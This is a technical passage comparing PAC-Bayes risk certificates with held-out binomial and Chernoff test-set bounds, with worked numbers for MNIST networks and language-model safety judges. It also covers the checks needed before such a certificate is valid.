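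This case also has a simple remedy within the old theory. The Seeger–Langford bound holds for all posteriors at once, so one can apply it to the other hypothesis alone, whose divergence from the prior is practically zero. Adding 0.001 for the part left out gives a certificate of 0.141 for the original posterior, which is lower than either bound.

The paper also derives a version for kl. For large n, this version replaces the divergence with a term of order KL(Q||P) × √TV(Q, P), where TV is the total variation distance, but multiplies the bound by a factor of order (log n)^(3/2). Neither version is likely to help with the certificates for neural networks, where the total variation distance is almost exactly 1.

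## Do they beat holding out a test set?

PAC-Bayes bounds usually do not beat holding out a test set. Once a user can spare a few dozen labelled examples, a bound computed on those examples is often lower than a PAC-Bayes bound computed on all the rest. The case for PAC-Bayes is strongest when data are so scarce that holding any out would badly damage the predictor. Even then, a held-out bound gave the lowest guarantee in the most careful comparison so far, though it was not the Chernoff bound used as a benchmark up to now.

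### The exact held-out bound

The Chernoff bound is an approximation. Under the 0–1 loss, the number of errors on held-out examples follows a binomial distribution, like the number of heads in n_test flips of a coin that lands heads with probability R, the population risk. A computer can therefore work out the chance of k or fewer errors exactly. The binomial tail bound is the largest risk for which this chance is still at least δ:

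R ≤ max{p : Σ_{i=0}^{k} C(n_test, i) p^i (1 − p)^(n_test−i) ≥ δ}

Clopper and Pearson published confidence intervals of this kind in 1934. With 18 held-out examples and δ = 0.1, the two bounds are:

| Errors in 18 | Binomial tail bound | Chernoff bound |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.120 | 0.120 |
| 1 | 0.199 | 0.244 |
| 2 | 0.269 | 0.328 |

Langford's tutorial derives the Chernoff bound by loosening the binomial one. The binomial calculation gives every outcome with at most k errors a weight of 1 and every other outcome 0. The Chernoff method replaces these weights with exp(β(k − X)), where X is the number of errors and β is any positive number. The new weights are never smaller than the old ones, so the bound is looser, but their average over coin flips has a simple formula. The β that gives the tightest Chernoff bound also minimises the Catoni bound.

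At a risk of 0.1995, the real chance of at most one error in 18 is 10%, but the Chernoff method gives 21.6%. The Chernoff bound is therefore higher, at 0.244, where the real chance is only 4.4%. With no errors, the two bounds agree, because no outcomes below k exist to be overweighted and a very large β gives all the outcomes above k almost no weight. The difference also shrinks with more data. For 100 errors on 1,000 examples and δ = 0.05, the binomial bound is 0.117 and the Chernoff bound is 0.125.

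The binomial bound fails with probability exactly δ only at certain values of the risk, because the number of errors is a whole number. With 18 examples and δ = 0.1, a risk of 0.15 exceeds the bound only if the predictor makes no errors, which happens 5.4% of the time. Langford calls the bound "essentially, perfectly tight" because he takes the failure probability to be δ for any classifier whose error is large enough.

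The binomial bound requires errors of 0 or 1, so it does not cover the Brier loss, which needs the Chernoff bound or something similar. It does cover randomised predictors because, as Foong and colleagues point out, one can draw a fresh hypothesis for each held-out example and count the errors.

### How many held-out examples match a certificate?

Suppose a predictor has the same error rate on the training data as on held-out data. The Seeger–Langford and Chernoff bounds then invert kl at the same point, and the lower bound is the one with the smaller right-hand side. The Chernoff bound is lower as soon as the held-out set has more than

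n × log(1/δ) / [KL(Q||P) + log(2√n/δ)]

examples. For three certificates from earlier sections, this gives:

| Certificate | Numerator, in nats | Value | Held-out examples that match it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Running example, n = 1,000 | 27 | 0.184 | 110 |
| Best safety judge on Egida, n = 792 | 80 | 0.360 | 30 |
| Dziugaite and Roy's smaller MNIST network, n = 55,000 | 5,154 | 0.161 | 36 |

In the last row, a single error on 36 held-out images would have given about the same guarantee as the PAC-Bayes calculation on 55,000. The formula doesn't account for any harm to the predictor from training on fewer examples, but losing 36 of 55,000 images can hardly matter.

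Priors trained on part of the data give much smaller divergences, but they require splitting the data, as holding out a test set does. In the 2020 experiments of Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues, the network at the centre of the prior was trained without the 30,000 MNIST images used to compute the bound, so those images were a valid test set for it. If its error on them was close to its test error of 0.0104, its binomial bound is about 0.0115. The PAC-Bayes bound reported for the final predictor, which was no more accurate, is 0.0155.

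### Can a PAC-Bayes bound reduce to the binomial tail?

If the posterior equals the prior, the learner has ignored the data, so the whole training set is in effect a held-out set. An ideal PAC-Bayes bound would then equal the binomial tail bound. No bound from the general theorem can do this, because the lowest value that any comparator can reach is the conjectured kl bound, which equals the Chernoff bound when the divergence is zero. The binomial bound is lower than the Chernoff bound whenever there is at least one error and at least one correct prediction.

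Foong and colleagues therefore ask, in their Open Problem 2, for a PAC-Bayes bound that reduces to the binomial tail bound when Q = P. This is harder than removing the log(2√n) term, because the conjectured kl bound, even if proved, would only match the looser Chernoff bound in that case.

The Occam bound covers single hypotheses, so it can use the exact binomial calculation. If the predictor in the running example is a single hypothesis with prior probability e^(−20), the binomial version certifies 0.172 and the Chernoff version 0.176. To prove that nobody can improve the Occam bound without extra information, Langford constructs a learning problem in which each classifier reads a single feature and the classifiers err independently. The binomial version fails on this problem with probability at least δ − δ², which is 4.75% for δ = 0.05. The difficulty in Open Problem 2 therefore comes from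 posteriors spread over many hypotheses.

Three later papers come close to the problem but don't solve it. Wu and Seldin combine the two methods by using a PAC-Bayes bound for the difference between the posterior's loss and that of a fixed reference predictor, and the binomial tail for the reference's own errors. The binomial calculation is exact, but the bound on the difference keeps its PAC-Bayes penalty even if Q equals P.

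*Tighter PAC-Bayes Bounds Through Coin-Betting* (2023) gives a bound that was consistently lower than Maurer's in simulations. For 0–1 losses, this bound coincides with one based on kl, so it presumably can't be lower than the Chernoff value when Q = P.

*A DPI-PAC-Bayesian Framework for Generalization Bounds* starts from the data-processing inequality, by which passing two distributions through the same process cannot make them easier to tell apart. For a finite set of hypotheses and a uniform prior, this approach removes the log(2√n) term and gives the Chernoff version of the Occam bound, which already follows from a union bound. With any other prior, it is looser than the Occam bound because every hypothesis incurs the penalty of the one with the lowest prior probability.

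A solution would matter mainly for small samples. The two held-out bounds differ by 0.045 with one error in 18 examples, but by only 0.004 in the single-hypothesis version of the running example.

### An experiment with everything tuned

Foong and colleagues wanted to know how low each kind of bound could go with every part optimised. They used meta-learning, which trains a learning algorithm on many related tasks so that it does well on new ones.

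Each task was to classify points on a line. The researchers drew a random smooth function, picked inputs uniformly between −2 and 2, and labelled each input by the sign of the function there. They kept only tasks in which the two labels were about equally common. A task had 30 or 60 examples, and another 300 served only to estimate the population risk. The researchers used 80,000 tasks for training and 1,024 for evaluation, and set δ to 0.1 throughout.

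The learning algorithm was a neural network that maps a data set to a Gaussian distribution over a classifier's weights. For the PAC-Bayes bounds, the researchers trained one such network to produce the posterior and another to produce the prior, which could depend on 0% to 80% of the examples. They also learned β for the Catoni bound and a convex comparator for a further bound. They then adjusted the posterior for each evaluation task with up to 3,000 steps of gradient descent on the bound. The bounds remain valid because everything learned in advance came from other tasks.

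For the held-out bounds, the algorithm learned from one part of the examples to make few errors on the rest. Both held-out bounds rise with the number of errors, so the researchers used one algorithm for both. Its classifiers became nearly deterministic during training, and the researchers then made them fully deterministic.

Seeger–Langford was the loosest of the PAC-Bayes bounds because it has nothing to tune. The Catoni bound and the learned comparator gave almost the same average as the conjectured kl bound, which no comparator can beat, so a single well-chosen β was nearly optimal for these tasks. With 40% of the data used for the prior, the Catoni bound and the learned comparator were slightly lower than the Chernoff bound at any split.

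But the binomial tail bound was lower still. The best guarantee overall came from learning on 40% of the examples and testing on the other 60%. With 30 examples, that is 12 for learning and 18 for testing, as in the table at the start of this section. If the classifier makes no errors on the 18, its error bound is 0.120. A PAC-Bayes bound that has a fixed prior and uses all 30 examples, with no training errors, matches this only if the divergence is at most 1.5 nats, even without a log(2√n) term. If the posterior is the prior restricted to a set of good classifiers, that set must hold more than a fifth of the prior's weight.

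The held-out predictor had the best guarantee, but at the 40% split its population risk was roughly double that of the PAC-Bayes predictors, which could learn from all the examples. A PAC-Bayes predictor is therefore the better choice here for making few mistakes, while the held-out predictor is better for proving a limit on them. Retraining the held-out predictor on all 30 examples would probably reduce its errors, but the bound would not cover the retrained version.

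It is unclear how far these results carry over to ordinary problems. The inputs had one dimension and the labels had no noise, so a classifier could make no errors, the case in which the Chernoff and binomial bounds agree. All priors and posteriors were Gaussian. More importantly, few people have 80,000 related tasks on which to tune a prior and β. Without them, the PAC-Bayes bounds would probably be looser, whereas for the held-out bounds only the learning algorithm needs tuning. The researchers also compared different splits without the union bound needed to choose the best one, but they did so for both kinds of bound.

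### Small real data sets

Langford compared the two approaches in 2005 on eight standard data sets with 145 to 1,428 examples. He trained support vector machines, which separate two classes with a plane in a transformed space, on 70% of each data set and computed the binomial bound on the other 30%, with δ = 0.01.

For the PAC-Bayes bound he used a standard Gaussian prior over the direction of the plane and a posterior of the same width, shifted by a distance μ towards the trained classifier. The divergence is then μ²/2. If the trained classifier gets an example right with normalised margin γ, which measures how far the example lies from the plane, the random predictor gets it wrong with the probability that a standard Gaussian variable exceeds μγ. A larger μ makes the random predictor agree more often with the trained classifier but increases the divergence. The user can choose μ after seeing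 the data.

The PAC-Bayes bound gave useful information, but Langford found it "still not competitive with the test set bounds". It improved somewhat when he computed it on all the data, but not enough to compete with them.

Suppose there are 145 examples, all classified correctly with a normalised margin of 0.3. The lowest PAC-Bayes certificate over all μ, with the constant Langford used, is 0.262. Holding out 44 of the examples and seeing no errors on them gives a bound of 0.099.

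Langford's bound was looser than necessary because its prior ignored the data and it had n + 1 in place of 2√n. His tutorial also contains a more favourable result for training-data bounds on decision trees, where an Occam bound on all the data was sometimes lower than a held-out bound on 20% of it, mainly on the smaller data sets.

Pérez-Ortiz, Rivasplata and colleagues (2021), in *Progress in Self-Certified Neural Networks*, reached the opposite conclusion to Foong and colleagues. They took four real data sets with 3,751 to 11,183 examples, removed up to 98% of each at random, and trained small neural networks on the rest. The PAC-Bayes method used all the remaining data, with 50% to 80% of it for the prior. The held-out method reserved 10% for testing. When at least 75% of the data had been removed, the Seeger–Langford certificates were clearly lower than both held-out bounds. On the two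 smallest data sets, Spambase and Bioresponse, the held-out bounds reached 0.7 to 0.8, while the PAC-Bayes certificates stayed below 0.2 and 0.5 respectively.

The 10% split explains much of this. With 98% of Spambase removed, 92 examples remain, and the test set has about nine. Even with no errors, nine examples give a bound of 0.311 at the study's 3.5% failure probability. Holding out half of the 92 would allow a bound as low as 0.070. Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues say that a 20% split, which is still only 18 examples, gave similar results.

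The Spambase numbers are also hard to reconcile with each other. At most 46 of the 92 examples entered the PAC-Bayes bound, so a certificate below 0.2 requires an error rate below 3% on them even if the divergence is zero. A held-out bound above 0.7 requires at least three errors on nine examples. Yet the paper reports that the two kinds of network had similar test errors on average over the data sets. One possible explanation is that the certificates were computed with the size of the full data set instead of the part not used for the prior, as the printed certificates in the 2020 paper seem to have been. With so few examples, this would lower the certificates considerably.

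### Held-out bounds for the safety judges

In an appendix, Lamb and colleagues compared the two approaches for their language-model judges. They held out between 0.1% and 50% of the training data, trained on the rest, and computed the Chernoff bound on the held-out part. They subtracted the PAC-Bayes certificate for a judge trained on all the training data from this bound.

| Benchmark | n | Largest advantage of PAC-Bayes | Held-out share at which the Chernoff bound becomes lower |
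|---|---|---|---|
| Egida | 792 | 0.27 | about 10% |
| OpenAI Moderation | 1,344 | 0.24 | about 10% |
| Aegis | 28,984 | not stated | about 1% |
| BeaverTails | 300,567 | the two stay within 0.03 of each other | not stated |

PAC-Bayes has a large advantage when very little data is held out. One percent of Egida is eight examples, which give a bound of 0.312 even if the judge makes no errors on them. Ten percent is 79 examples, and with that many or more, the held-out bound is lower than the PAC-Bayes bound. Lamb and colleagues conclude that PAC-Bayes helps most on the small benchmarks, where a competitive held-out bound takes a substantial share of the data. That is true, but on Egida that share is only 79 examples, and the exact binomial bound would need somewhat fewer.

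The benchmarks also come with test sets, so the PAC-Bayes certificates can be compared with test-set bounds. The judge with the lowest Egida certificate, 0.360, made 31 errors on the 196 test examples, which gives a binomial bound of about 0.21 at the same failure probability. Adding those examples to the training data instead would have lowered the PAC-Bayes certificate only to about 0.34, assuming a similar error rate and description length.

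A held-out bound also doesn't require a simplified model. Judges with the ordinary LoRA adaptor were more accurate, but their PAC-Bayes certificates were all 1.000. The best of these judges had a test error of 0.087 on Egida. Lamb and colleagues tried three sizes of adaptor at two levels of rounding for each of five models, so choosing the best judge on the test set means dividing δ by 30. Even after this correction, the binomial bound is about 0.16, less than half the best PAC-Bayes certificate.

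### What PAC-Bayes offers in return

The first advantage is that every example can be used for training. How much this helps depends on the learner. In the experiment with 30 points on a line, the extra data halved the error. Langford notes that for some combinations of problem and algorithm, training on the held-out examples too would have reduced the error from 0.5 to 0. But the most compressed safety judges have so few trainable numbers that they hardly need the extra data. Lamb and colleagues selected settings for one judge by the lowest certificate after training on everything, and also by the lowest error on a 10% validation set after training on the other 90%. The average test errors were 0.217 and 0.209 respectively, so the smaller training set did no visible harm.

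In the same experiment, selecting by certificate produced lower certificates on every benchmark, such as 0.394 instead of 0.568 on Egida. This is expected because both numbers are PAC-Bayes certificates and only one method selected for low ones. A user with a validation set would compute a held-out bound instead. If the selected judge's error on the 79 validation examples was close to its test error of 0.168, the Chernoff bound is about 0.33, even after dividing δ among the nine settings tried.

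PAC-Bayes also gives more freedom to choose a predictor after seeing the data, whereas on a held-out set each additional candidate uses up some of δ. For a finite list, though, this effect is small. Choosing the best of 100 predictors adds log 100, or 4.6 nats, far less than the 20 nats of divergence in the running example. The freedom is therefore most valuable during training, when the number of candidates is effectively unlimited. A user can train on a PAC-Bayes objective and still certify the result on held-out data.

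Lamb and colleagues argue that held-out bounds don't help explain why a model generalises. An adaptor of a thousand bits and one of a million bits get the same held-out bound if they make the same errors. A PAC-Bayes bound also depends on description length, so it can show whether simplicity is enough to explain good performance. This is a good reason for researchers to compute PAC-Bayes bounds, but not for someone who only needs a low, valid bound.

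*Combining Train Set and Test Set Bounds* (Langford, 2002) gives a theorem for combining any train set bound with any test set bound. The simplest way is to compute each with a failure probability of δ/2 and report the lower one. This adds only log 2, or 0.69 nats, to the Chernoff bound, and protects the user if the held-out set turns out to be too small.

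## What must be checked before the number is used as a certificate?

The calculation of 0.184 in the running example assumes that the prior was fixed in advance, the training error is known exactly, and the sample size was settled before the data arrived. In a real calculation, the user has to make sure these assumptions hold, which usually raises the number.

### The prior and the sample

The prior must not depend on the examples used to compute the bound, but it may depend on anything else, including other data from the same distribution. Lamb and colleagues use this freedom to build their prior around an existing safety model. They know of no overlap between their benchmarks and the training data of the safety models they used. An overlap would make the prior depend on those examples, and the proof would fail. A user who can't inspect a model's training data can avoid the problem by collecting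 the examples after the model's release.

The same rule applies to language model prompts. A prompt written before the user sees the sample adds nothing to the divergence, but if the user picks a prompt because it worked well on the sample, the bound has to include its description length.

If part of the sample was used to build the prior, n must be the number of remaining examples, both in the denominator and inside the logarithm. The examples must also be independent. A data set with several responses to the same prompt may contain much less information than one with the same number of independent examples, and the theorem doesn't apply if n is the number of responses.

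### Choices made with the data

The bound holds for every posterior at once, so the user can look at the sample to choose the training objective, the learning rate or when to stop training. But the user has to account for choices that change the prior or the formula.

A typical case is the width of a Gaussian prior. Dziugaite and Roy restrict the prior's variance to the values c·e^(−j/b) for j = 1, 2, 3, …, with b and c fixed in advance. The jth value gets 6δ/(π²j²) of the total failure probability δ, so choosing it adds log(π²j²/6) nats. If c is 0.1 and the best variance is about 0.01, this is 6.8 nats for b = 10 and 11.4 nats for the finer grid with b = 100. They treat the variance as continuous during training, then move it to a grid value before computing the bound.

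A shorter list raises the certificate less. If the user in the running example tried ten widths with equal shares of δ, the choice would add log 10, or 2.3 nats, and raise the certificate from 0.184 to 0.188. The same applies to random seeds when the seed determines the prior's centre. *Some theoretical improvements on the tightness of PAC-Bayes risk certificates* reports averages over ten seeds with an interval around each, and notes that these intervals describe variation between runs, not the confidence with which the bound holds.

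With a description-length prior, the user can account for a choice of settings by recording it in the file. Lamb and colleagues choose the best of up to 22 combinations of adaptor settings and bit-widths. Recording that choice takes 5 bits, or 3.5 nats, and they add one more bit to record whether the file is compressed. A union bound over the 22 combinations would add slightly less than 5 bits, log 22 or 3.1 nats, because it doesn't round up to whole bits. The user also needs to fix β or a grid of β values in advance, or else use the version of the Catoni bound that holds for all β.

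Lamb and colleagues certify five models on four benchmarks under two losses. Each of the 40 certificates has its own 5% failure probability, so the chance that at least one fails can exceed 5%. For all 40 to hold together with probability 95%, each would need a failure probability of 0.05/40, which adds 3.7 nats. This would raise the best Egida certificate for the error rate from 0.360 to about 0.365.

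### Estimating the Gibbs risk by sampling

A user who has to estimate the empirical Gibbs risk r(Q), as with a network whose weights are random, draws m hypotheses from Q and averages their training errors to get r̂. Dziugaite and Roy limit the sampling error with a Chernoff bound. With probability at least 1 − δ′ over the draws,

kl(r̂, r(Q)) ≤ log(2/δ′)/m

The certificate then takes two kl inversions. Write kl⁻¹(q, y) for the largest p for which kl(q, p) is at most y. The user computes

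r⁺ = kl⁻¹(r̂, log(2/δ′)/m)

and then

R(Q) ≤ kl⁻¹(r⁺, [KL(Q||P) + log(2√n/δ)]/n)

The total failure probability is at most δ + δ′. We need only an upper bound on r(Q), so log(1/δ′) can replace log(2/δ′).

Suppose r̂ is 0.10 in the running example, and the user divides the 5% into 4% for the PAC-Bayes bound and 1% for sampling. With the 2.3 nats for the prior's width included, the results are:

| Hypotheses drawn | Upper limit on r(Q) | Certificate |
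|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.1337 | 0.2302 |
| 10,000 | 0.1101 | 0.2011 |
| 150,000 | 0.1026 | 0.1916 |
| No sampling error | 0.1000 | 0.1884 |

*Some theoretical improvements on the tightness of PAC-Bayes risk certificates* uses 150,000 draws, as Dziugaite and Roy did. So many are needed partly because the Chernoff bound treats each draw as a coin flip, although the training error of a sampled network usually varies little from draw to draw. The empirical Bernstein bound, which Wu and Seldin used for other purposes, accounts for this small variation. If the standard deviation between draws is one percentage point, it limits r(Q) to 0.1016 with 10,000 draws, which is tighter than the Chernoff bound with 150,000.

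The PAC-Bayes bound holds for all posteriors at once, but the sampling bound holds for only one. If the user estimates r(Q) for twenty posteriors and reports the lowest certificate, it may be the lowest only because the sampled hypotheses happened to give a low estimate. The simplest remedy is to choose the posterior first and then draw new hypotheses for the final estimate.

### Rounding upwards

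In the original example, kl inversion gives 0.1839. Rounding this to 0.18 would make the certificate invalid, because the bound still allows a population risk of 0.183. A binary search should therefore return the upper end of its last interval, and any rounding for print should also be upward. If there are two inversions, this applies to both.

Newton's method, which Dziugaite and Roy use, does not underestimate the solution when it starts from a point above q, apart from rounding error. This is because kl(q, p) is convex in p, so its tangent lies below it and reaches the target value at or to the right of the true solution. If a step lands above 1, the method can be restarted closer to the solution.

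The Catoni bound for all β is another safe option. Each β gives a valid limit, so a poor search for the best one can only make the certificate looser.

### The loss that matters

Gradient descent needs a smooth loss, so people often train on one loss and want a guarantee for another. Dziugaite and Roy train on a scaled logistic loss, which is never below the 0–1 loss but has no upper limit, so the Seeger–Langford bound doesn't apply to it. They evaluate the certificate with the 0–1 loss.

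A bounded training loss is easier to misread, because the theorem does apply and gives a number that looks like an error rate. For example, suppose the loss in a two-class task is cross-entropy, with probabilities cut off below at 0.00001 and the result divided by log(100,000) to keep it from exceeding 1. A wrong answer can then have a loss as small as 0.06, so a certificate of 0.02 for this loss guarantees only that the error rate is at most 0.33. The user should recompute the training error with the 0–1 loss and invert kl again, which requires no further training.

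### What the number covers

The certificate bounds the average error rate of hypotheses drawn from Q. If its value is 0.1916, Q could still put 38% of its weight on hypotheses that err half the time, if the rest made no errors. A user who draws one hypothesis and keeps it has no guarantee that it is one of the accurate ones.

The certified error rate is also an average over examples. If one response in ten is unsafe, a judge that calls everything safe has an error rate of only 10%. Bounding the rate of missed unsafe responses requires a separate certificate, computed on unsafe examples alone, with n equal to the number of those examples.

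What the certificate covers also depends on how the examples were labelled and selected. On Egida, the correct answer is the majority vote of five annotators, so the certificate bounds how often the judge disagrees with that vote. Lamb and colleagues removed Egida and Aegis entries with prompts over 5,000 characters or responses over 10,000. The certificates for these benchmarks therefore don't cover longer texts, which a deployed judge may well receive.

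### Predictors that are not random

Most users want a predictor that gives the same answer every time. One option is a majority vote, which gives the answer favoured by more than half of Q's weight. Germain and colleagues include a short proof that its risk is at most twice the Gibbs risk. Whenever the vote is wrong, predictors with at least half of Q's weight are wrong, so the Gibbs predictor's expected loss on that example is at least 1/2. Averaging over examples gives the factor of 2. In the running example, the certificate for the vote is 0.3832.

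The vote can be far better than that. If 49% of Q's weight is wrong on every example, the Gibbs risk is 0.49 but the vote is always right. Germain and colleagues therefore also use the disagreement d, the probability that two hypotheses drawn from Q give different answers. Their C-bound applies a one-sided form of Chebyshev's inequality to the margin of the vote:

risk of the vote ≤ 1 − (1 − 2R(Q))² / (1 − 2d)

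for a Gibbs risk below 1/2. With a Gibbs risk of 0.30 and a disagreement of 0.40, this is 0.20, while the factor of 2 gives 0.60. A certificate needs an upper limit on R(Q) and a lower limit on d that hold together, but unlabelled data are enough to estimate d.

The C-bound is tighter than the factor-of-2 bound exactly when the disagreement d is larger than the Gibbs risk R(Q). This makes it useful for ensembles of weak, varied classifiers, but less so for a posterior concentrated around one trained network. For example, with a Gibbs risk of 0.02 and a disagreement of 0.01, the C-bound gives 0.060 and the factor-of-2 bound gives 0.04.

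Neither result covers the network at the centre of Q, which is what people usually deploy. If the loss is convex in the weights, Jensen's inequality shows that this network's risk is at most the Gibbs risk, but losses of neural networks are generally not convex in the weights. Lemire Paquin, Chaib-Draa and Giguère (2026), in *Smoothness-Based Derandomization of PAC-Bayes Bounds*, start from an exact identity. If w is the average of the weights under Q, then

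R(w) = r(w) + [R(Q) − r(Q)] + Ω

Ω = [R(w) − R(Q)] − [r(w) − r(Q)]

A PAC-Bayes bound limits the bracketed expression in the first line. Ω is the change in the gap between population and empirical risk when one replaces the random predictor with its centre. Lemire Paquin and colleagues bound Ω using the Rademacher complexity, a measure of how well a class of functions can fit random noise. The resulting terms depend on how sharply the network's outputs respond to changes in the weights, and they vanish as n grows. Some earlier work based on classification margins left a term that did not vanish.

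The new method requires a smooth loss, so it doesn't bound the error rate directly. It can bound a smooth loss that is never below the 0–1 loss, but this adds another source of looseness. Narrowing the posterior shrinks the extra terms but tends to increase the divergence from a wide prior.

Lamb and colleagues use a posterior that puts all its weight on one model, so there is no sampling error or factor of 2, and one pass over the data gives the training error. But the certificate applies to the rounded model, so the user has to deploy that model rather than the more precise version it came from.

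### Checking again as data arrive

Suppose a user computes the certificate at 1,000 examples, finds it too high, and collects more data until the certificate looks good. The sample size then depends on the data, so the ordinary bound is no longer valid. If the user plans the checks in advance, a union bound is enough to keep the certificate valid. With five checks, it adds 1.6 nats to the complexity term at each check, which raises the certificate at 1,000 examples from 0.184 to 0.187.

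For an unlimited number of checks, Chugg and colleagues provide a bound that holds at every sample size t simultaneously:

kl(r(Q), R(Q)) ≤ [KL(Q||P) + log(I_kl(t̄)/δ) + log(1.645 × (log₂ 2t)²)] / t̄

where t̄ is the largest power of 2 that is not above t. The last logarithm grows extremely slowly, and is 5.3 nats at t = 1,000. Replacing t with t̄ matters more. At 1,000 examples t̄ is only 512, and the certificate is 0.236. At 1,024 examples, with the same training error and divergence, it is 0.191. Chugg and colleagues note that the steps can be smaller than a factor of 2. With steps of 10%, the certificate at 1,000 examples is about 0.20, although the slow logarithm rises to 9.1 nats.

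The version that covers sample sizes from a preset n upwards is as tight as the ordinary bound at n, but its right-hand side stays the same as more data arrive. If a user sets n = 1,000 and stops at 4,000 with the same training error and divergence, the certificate is still 0.183, whereas a bound planned for 4,000 examples would give 0.139. It therefore suits a user who expects to stop soon after n.

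### When the data change

A certificate for a safety judge depends on the model whose output the judge rates, that model's settings and system prompt, and the mix of user prompts. If any of these changes, the certificate must be recalculated on labelled examples from the new source. The BeaverTails responses come from Alpaca-7B, a small language model from 2023, so the certificate of 0.169 gives no guarantee for the output of a current model. The Egida certificate of 0.360 applies to a mixture of responses from ten models. If each model contributes a tenth of the responses, a judge could be wrong about every response from one of them and still have an error rate below 0.360 on the mixture.

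If the total variation distance between the old and new distributions is at most 0.1, the risk can rise by at most 0.1. But the user needs to know this distance and can't determine it from the training data alone.

Under covariate shift, the inputs change but the correct answer for each input stays the same. Enabe and Provasi (2026), in *Anytime PAC-Bayes for Constrained Density-Ratio Networks Under Covariate Shift*, weight each old example by how much more common it is in the new data. They train a network to estimate this ratio. The difference between the new population risk and the weighted training error then has two parts:

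- the error from using an estimated ratio in place of the true one
- the usual gap between population and empirical risk, now for the weighted loss

A PAC-Bayes bound limits the gap between empirical and expected loss, but not the error from estimating the ratio. For a loss between 0 and 1, that error is at most the average absolute error of the estimated ratio, and more labelled examples don't reduce it unless the estimate also improves.

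Large weights also loosen the bound. If the weights can reach 5, one has to divide the weighted loss by 5 to keep it between 0 and 1, then multiply the resulting bound by 5. In the running example, a weighted training error of 0.10 gives a bound of 0.356 instead of 0.184, before any allowance for errors in the ratio. The method can't help with inputs that never occur in the old data, such as a new kind of attack.

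Enabe and Provasi tested the method on artificial data and public tables of real data. In one case, the bound for a fixed sample size fell short of its promised coverage, and coverage across the data splits varied with the size of the shift in the labels. They conclude that the fault lay in the assumption about labels, not the certificate. That seems reasonable, but a user needs labelled examples from the new distribution to check the assumption, and with a few dozen of those, a held-out bound may be the better choice.

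### Is a better formula worth looking for?

If the certificate is valid but too high, two calculations show where to look for an improvement. The first is the conjectured kl bound, which no comparator can beat on average (Foong et al., Corollary 3). The second is the valid bound with the divergence set to zero, which is the lowest certificate a better prior could give with the same training error and sample size.

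| Case | Valid bound | Conjectured value | Valid bound with zero divergence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 examples, training error 0.10, divergence 1 nat | 0.389 | 0.317 | 0.361 |
| Running example | 0.184 | 0.176 | 0.140 |
| Dziugaite and Roy's smaller MNIST network | 0.161 | 0.161 | 0.031 |

The MNIST row is based on an assumed training error of about 0.028, worked back from the certificate. For MNIST, any effort should go into the prior or the data. With 30 examples, however, a well-chosen β or the exact value of I_kl(n) could help more than a better prior.

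The difference between the first two columns comes from a single sample, so it is only an estimate of the average saving.

The conjectured value can serve as a certificate only once someone proves it valid, and the 2026 bound by Lamb and colleagues still includes a logarithm of n. There are two exceptions: the Occam bound covers single hypotheses with positive prior probability, such as the safety judges, and Catoni's result covers posteriors with no training errors.
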